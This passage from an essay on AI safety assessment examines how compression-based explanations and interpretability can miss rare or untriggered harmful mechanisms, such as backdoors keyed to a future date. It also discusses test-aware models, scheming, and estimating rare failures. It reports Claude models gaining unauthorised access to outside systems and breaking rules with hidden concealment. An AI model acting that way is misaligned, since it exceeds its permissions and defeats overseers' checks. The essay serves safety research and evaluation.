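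The claim about ordinary inputs hardly needs a mechanistic explanation. If a million randomly sampled ordinary inputs produce no failures, the failure rate on such inputs is below about three in a million with 95% confidence, whatever happens inside the network. Claims about new inputs are harder to support, because a simplified model that matches the network on familiar inputs can fail to match it on unfamiliar ones.

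The claim that a network contains no harmful mechanism is the hardest to support, because any unexplained part of the network could contain one, however many harmless circuits have been found. A single well-tested circuit can prove that a harmful mechanism exists.

### How rare a mechanism can be before the code drops it

The two-part code makes it easy to overlook rare mechanisms. Suppose a mechanism takes *k* bits to describe and acts on a share *p* of the *N* inputs in the data. Each time it acts, an explanation that includes it needs *c* fewer bits of corrections than one that leaves it out. MDL keeps the mechanism only if

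*pNc* > *k*.

Suppose a mechanism takes *k* = 5,000 bits to describe, the data contain *N* = 1,000,000 inputs, and including the mechanism saves *c* = 10 bits on each input where it acts. A saving of ten bits means that, without the mechanism, the explanation gives the network's actual output about a thousandth of the probability it should. Including the mechanism shortens the total description only if it acts on more than 500 inputs, or 1 in 2,000. MDL drops a mechanism of this length that acts less often, even if it sends users' passwords to a stranger.

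The full message still includes the rare cases, as corrections. If the mechanism acts 100 times, listing the corrections takes 1,000 bits, fewer than the 5,000 needed to describe the mechanism that caused them. An assessor who read the corrections might notice that they had something in common. But researchers usually publish the explanation and summarise the corrections as an average error.

A larger dataset helps because the mechanism's description appears in the message only once, while the savings grow with every case.

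| Inputs in the data | Rarest mechanism that MDL keeps |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 1 in 20,000,000 |

In every row, the mechanism has to act about 500 times. If its trigger never appears in the data, *p* is zero, so *pNc* is zero however large *N* is. Even with a billion more documents from before 2032, the shortest explanation of that model's behaviour would not include the 2032 check.

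Real misconduct can be very rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. If including a mechanism in the explanation saved 10 bits on each of the four incidents, it would save 40 bits in total. A mechanism that took 5,000 bits to describe and acted only in those four cases would have to save more than 1,250 bits on each to be included in the shortest explanation of the transcripts.

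Restricting the data to relevant situations raises the rate but not the number of cases. Three of the incidents came from roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. MDL could still keep a mechanism behind the incidents if it also acts often in ordinary work, for example by making a model persist with a task.

### Describing the weights instead of the behaviour

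A mechanism that never acts still takes up space in the weights, so how often it acts may not matter if the explanation has to reproduce those weights. Suppose the 2032 check and its consequences occupy 1,000 weights of 8 bits each. Copying them takes 8,000 bits. If a 5,000-bit description is enough to recover them exactly, using it saves 3,000 bits under MDL, even if the mechanism has never acted.

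But if that description took 9,000 bits, MDL would favor copying the weights as plain numbers. The message would contain the whole mechanism without explaining what it does, so a complete description of the weights can leave a dangerous part unexplained.

Frequency also matters again if researchers tolerate errors in the weights and judge them by their effect on outputs. When Bushnaq's team split a language model into components, removing the remainder raised the loss by only 0.01. A mechanism that changed the model's predictions by 10 bits on one token in 700 could account for the whole rise. The average therefore doesn't rule out such a mechanism in the remainder, though nothing suggests there is one.

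### Weighting errors by harm and searching for failures

One remedy is to count harmful errors more heavily than others. If an error about stolen passwords counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary error, the threshold in the example falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 2,000,000. A single case among a million inputs is then enough to keep the mechanism in the explanation.

The weighted total is the length of a message describing an altered dataset, in which each harmful case appears 1,000 times. This change is sensible for a safety assessor, but it comes from a judgement about harm, not from compression. Someone also has to define harm well enough to score every output. ARC needs such a scoring function for its own plans, and its researcher Michael Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. Weighting also doesn't help with a trigger that never appears in the data, because there are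 no cases to weight.

Assessors can instead search for inputs on which the explanation fails. If a search raises the frequency of a trigger from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100, a sample of 50,000 inputs will contain about 500 cases instead of probably none. Anthropic's scan was a search of this kind, applied to existing records. Anthropic looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and then used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that had them. How reassuring it is to find nothing depends on how much the search covers. An earlier, narrower search had missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident.

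Searching is harder when the model can recognise a test. Hilton points out that an intelligent model may detect that old newspaper articles have been redated to 2032, because other details will be inconsistent. A trigger could be even harder to find if it required an input that a hash function turns into a long string of zeros. The model could check this quickly, but a tester might have no practical way to find such an input. Adversarial ablation, which intervenes inside the network, can expose parts that an explanation wrongly treats as unimportant, but it doesn't necessarily show which real inputs would activate them.

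### Estimating the probability of rare failures

ARC hopes to estimate the probability of a failure without first finding an example of it. Low-probability estimation starts with a distribution of inputs *D*, a model *M* and a test *C* that returns 1 for a catastrophic output. The task is to estimate

P(*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1), for *x* drawn from *D*,

when this probability is too small to measure by sampling. With a budget of a billion runs, for example, the method would be for failures rarer than one in a billion. Such small probabilities matter because they can rise sharply when the inputs change.

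Hilton describes how this could help with the 2032 model. A tester who can't write a convincing article from the future can randomise the details, such as the president's name, so that a few combinations might make the model misbehave. Suppose three neurons each respond to one detail, and the model misbehaves only when all three are active. If each is active on one input in 1,000, independently of the others, all three are active on one in a billion. A million samples would probably include no failures, but they would include about 1,000 examples of each neuron being active. An estimator based on how the neurons combine could multiply the three probabilities to get the failure rate.

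This also suggests that a short explanation would have to describe activations as well as outputs. If it describes only outputs, including the three neurons saves no bits, because on their own they don't change the outputs. If it has to describe activations too, each neuron is active often enough to be worth including. But the estimate still depends on the neurons being unrelated. If real articles from 2032 activate all three together, the true probability in that year could be close to 1.

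Hilton and colleagues tested several methods on language models with one, two or four layers. They chose an output token, such as "tree", and called it a catastrophe if the model ranked that token first. These events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and the team used a billion runs to find the true probabilities.

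The best method based on internal values split the final activations from each run into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This assumes that the two parts are independent, and it turns a thousand runs into a million artificial combinations to check. The main alternative was importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for this in the estimate. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the method using recombined activations and then ordinary sampling.

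The result doesn't yet favour explanations over searching. The recombination method used only the last hidden layer, so it didn't test what a full account of the mechanism could do. ARC wants to go much further by recording structure during training, using it to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and training the model to reduce that estimate. ARC would learn about real inputs from samples, on the assumption that these inputs, unlike the model, haven't been optimised to mislead anyone. That assumption is weaker when the inputs include text written by other AI systems.

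### Why simplicity doesn't favour explaining misconduct

In an online discussion of ARC's agenda, one participant accepted that a preference for simplicity, combined with evidence, might explain how deep learning produces good models of the world. But the same preference gives no reason to explain scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims. An explanation would have to use bits to describe scheming, even though scheming has no effect on measured performance and makes nothing else simpler. It would also have to leave out countless other details that don't affect performance, and simplicity alone gives no basis for choosing which details to include.

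MDL can produce misleading confidence. Suppose an explanation fits all the data, and we add a mechanism whose trigger never appears in the data. The new explanation fits equally well but is, say, 5,000 bits longer. If we treat code lengths as probabilities, the odds against the added mechanism are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ to 1, even though nobody has examined the network for it. Training may rarely produce such mechanisms, but showing that requires separate evidence about training.

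ARC has more recently answered that it no longer needs to decide which parts of a network to explain. For a network with a trillion parameters, it hopes to find an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters that covers all the structure the network learned in training. Answering a very specific question might require adding roughly as many bits of information as it takes to specify the question. This avoids the objection by giving up on a short explanation, and ARC acknowledges that it makes the programme more ambitious.

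Simplicity would still have a role in describing the data. ARC is willing to accept without explanation that "Obama" follows "Barack" in text, because that fact is simple. It would not accept "This model always behaves well" in the same way, because that claim is about as complicated as the model. Here, a preference for short assumptions makes it harder to assume that a model is safe.

### What Anthropic's 2026 reports use interpretability for

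Anthropic gives interpretability a limited role in its risk assessments. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment from them alone. It combines several kinds of evidence, including the model's measured capabilities, its training and its similarity to earlier models.

Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks investigating Opus 4.6. Anthropic thought this would probably have revealed misaligned goals that were active in a broad variety of contexts, but didn't think it was likely to reveal misalignment that was inactive in the contexts studied. The frequency threshold implies the same limit, although the investigators weren't minimising a code length.

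Anthropic also tried to test whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would never see it, but still at least once in wider use. Anthropic had no confidence in the results because it had so much trouble getting the model to perform the task properly.

A more successful use of interpretability was to improve behavioural tests. Anthropic used steering vectors, which are directions added to or subtracted from a model's activations, to suppress features that might cause the model to treat the situation as a test. Anthropic ran most of its important evaluations both with and without them. Steering vectors can be useful without being part of a complete explanation, as long as they have the intended effect.

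Researchers also use interpretability to investigate misconduct they already know about. *Section 4a*, part of a third-party summary of the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, covers cases in which the model broke rules. Internal representations of concealment and rule violation were active in these cases even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another part of the summary, says the tools included dictionary learning and activation verbalizers, which put activations into words. Researchers would still need interventions to test whether a feature labelled "concealment" helped cause an action.

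By November, Anthropic was using such interpretability tools to score the transcripts of its automated tests. An investigator reviews each transcript with the tools, and a judge scores how strongly the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it makes. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, the level for a connection to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, it is hard to know how far the tests predict what the model will do in real use.

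Anthropic's August report calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". For context-dependent misalignment, it argues that the expected harm is low and that other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It acknowledges as a limitation that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. In assessing Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". Citing the August report, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents, so the new evidence came from the models' behavior, not from an explanation of their internals.

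### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

People who want to rely more on interpretability often argue that a deceptive AI could say anything its developers want to hear but would find it much harder to disguise its thoughts. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to accept this argument. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he says that people who make it hold behavioural tests to high standards but don't apply the same standards to interpretability. Researchers miss features, their tools introduce errors, and they can't check their explanations of large models against known correct ones. He also suspects that models combine some clean structure with a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules.

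Nanda's central objection concerns proving that something is absent. He asks whether ruling out deception requires understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. He thinks finding deception would be strong evidence, but failing to find it would be weak evidence that it is absent. He is less sure about the distant future, because large numbers of AI researchers might make discoveries that people can't foresee.

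One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. The frequency threshold would then be an advantage, since a rare harmful mechanism missing from the explanation would also be missing from the system in use. But rare useful mechanisms would be missing too, and the sparse version of Bushnaq's language model had already lost much of what the original had learned. Another commenter estimated that existing explanations account for only 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they cover. Nanda adds that an SAE's exact activation values might carry information missing from its labels, so the part that people think they understand could still contain something unwanted.

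Nanda recommends using interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. A probe that needs little compute could monitor a model in use and trigger a more compute-intensive check when it detects something suspicious. Suppose behavioural tests miss one dangerous model in ten and an internal check misses half. If their errors are independent, both miss only one in twenty. But if both use the same prompts, both may miss a mechanism that none of those prompts triggers, and the internal check then adds much less.

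The pragmatic approach judges an interpretability method by whether it helps with a practical task. Leo Gao defends the ambitious alternative, which looks for circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He expects deeper understanding to remain useful as models change, whereas a method that works on one model may fail on the next. Nanda once shared the most ambitious hopes for the field, but Robert Wiblin reports in an interview summary that Nanda now thinks that vision is probably dead.

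The two approaches need different things from a short explanation. A probe that detects misconduct on new examples is useful even if nobody knows why it works. Anyone who claims that a network contains no harmful mechanism has to explain nearly everything in it, and current methods are far from doing that. A narrower goal is to prove that a particular circuit can't do something on a precisely defined set of inputs. Such a proof could support one claim in a safety case, as long as other safeguards cover everything outside that set.

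### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor who receives a short explanation as safety evidence should first ask which coding scheme was used to measure its length. The developers should have chosen the scheme before they searched for explanations, and they should report whether another reasonable scheme changes the ranking. If the preferred explanation is 50 bits shorter than its rival under one scheme and 50 bits longer under another, its length is no reason to believe it. The assessor also needs to know whether the scheme encodes outputs, activations or weights, because a mechanism that never acted may be missing from one description and present in another.

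The developers should show the error left over, broken down by type of input, along with the worst cases they found and how long they searched. An average isn't enough, because an average error of *r* bits per input could hide a mechanism that acts on up to *r*/*c* of the inputs and causes *c* bits of error each time. For example, if *c* is 10, an average of 0.005 bits leaves room for misconduct on 1 input in 2,000. The assessor can compare that rate with how often people will use the system. At a million uses a day, it would allow up to 500 cases a day.

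A list of rival explanations should include the ones that failed and the experiment that ruled out each one. At least one rival should consist of the preferred explanation plus a harmful mechanism. If the only argument against this rival is that it is longer, the developers haven't tested for the harmful mechanism.

Finally, after the team that proposed an explanation has committed to its predictions, someone else should choose new interventions to test them. The tests should include changes to parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, and networks in which another team has planted a harmful mechanism. In one exercise, a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and didn't flag two harmless ones. Three successes out of three are encouraging, but at the 95% confidence level they are compatible with a method that finds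 only 37% of such models. It would take 29 successes in a row to show a detection rate of at least 90%. The three models also weren't explicitly trained to conceal the sabotage. A harder test would plant mechanisms whose triggers are absent from the data that the investigators receive.
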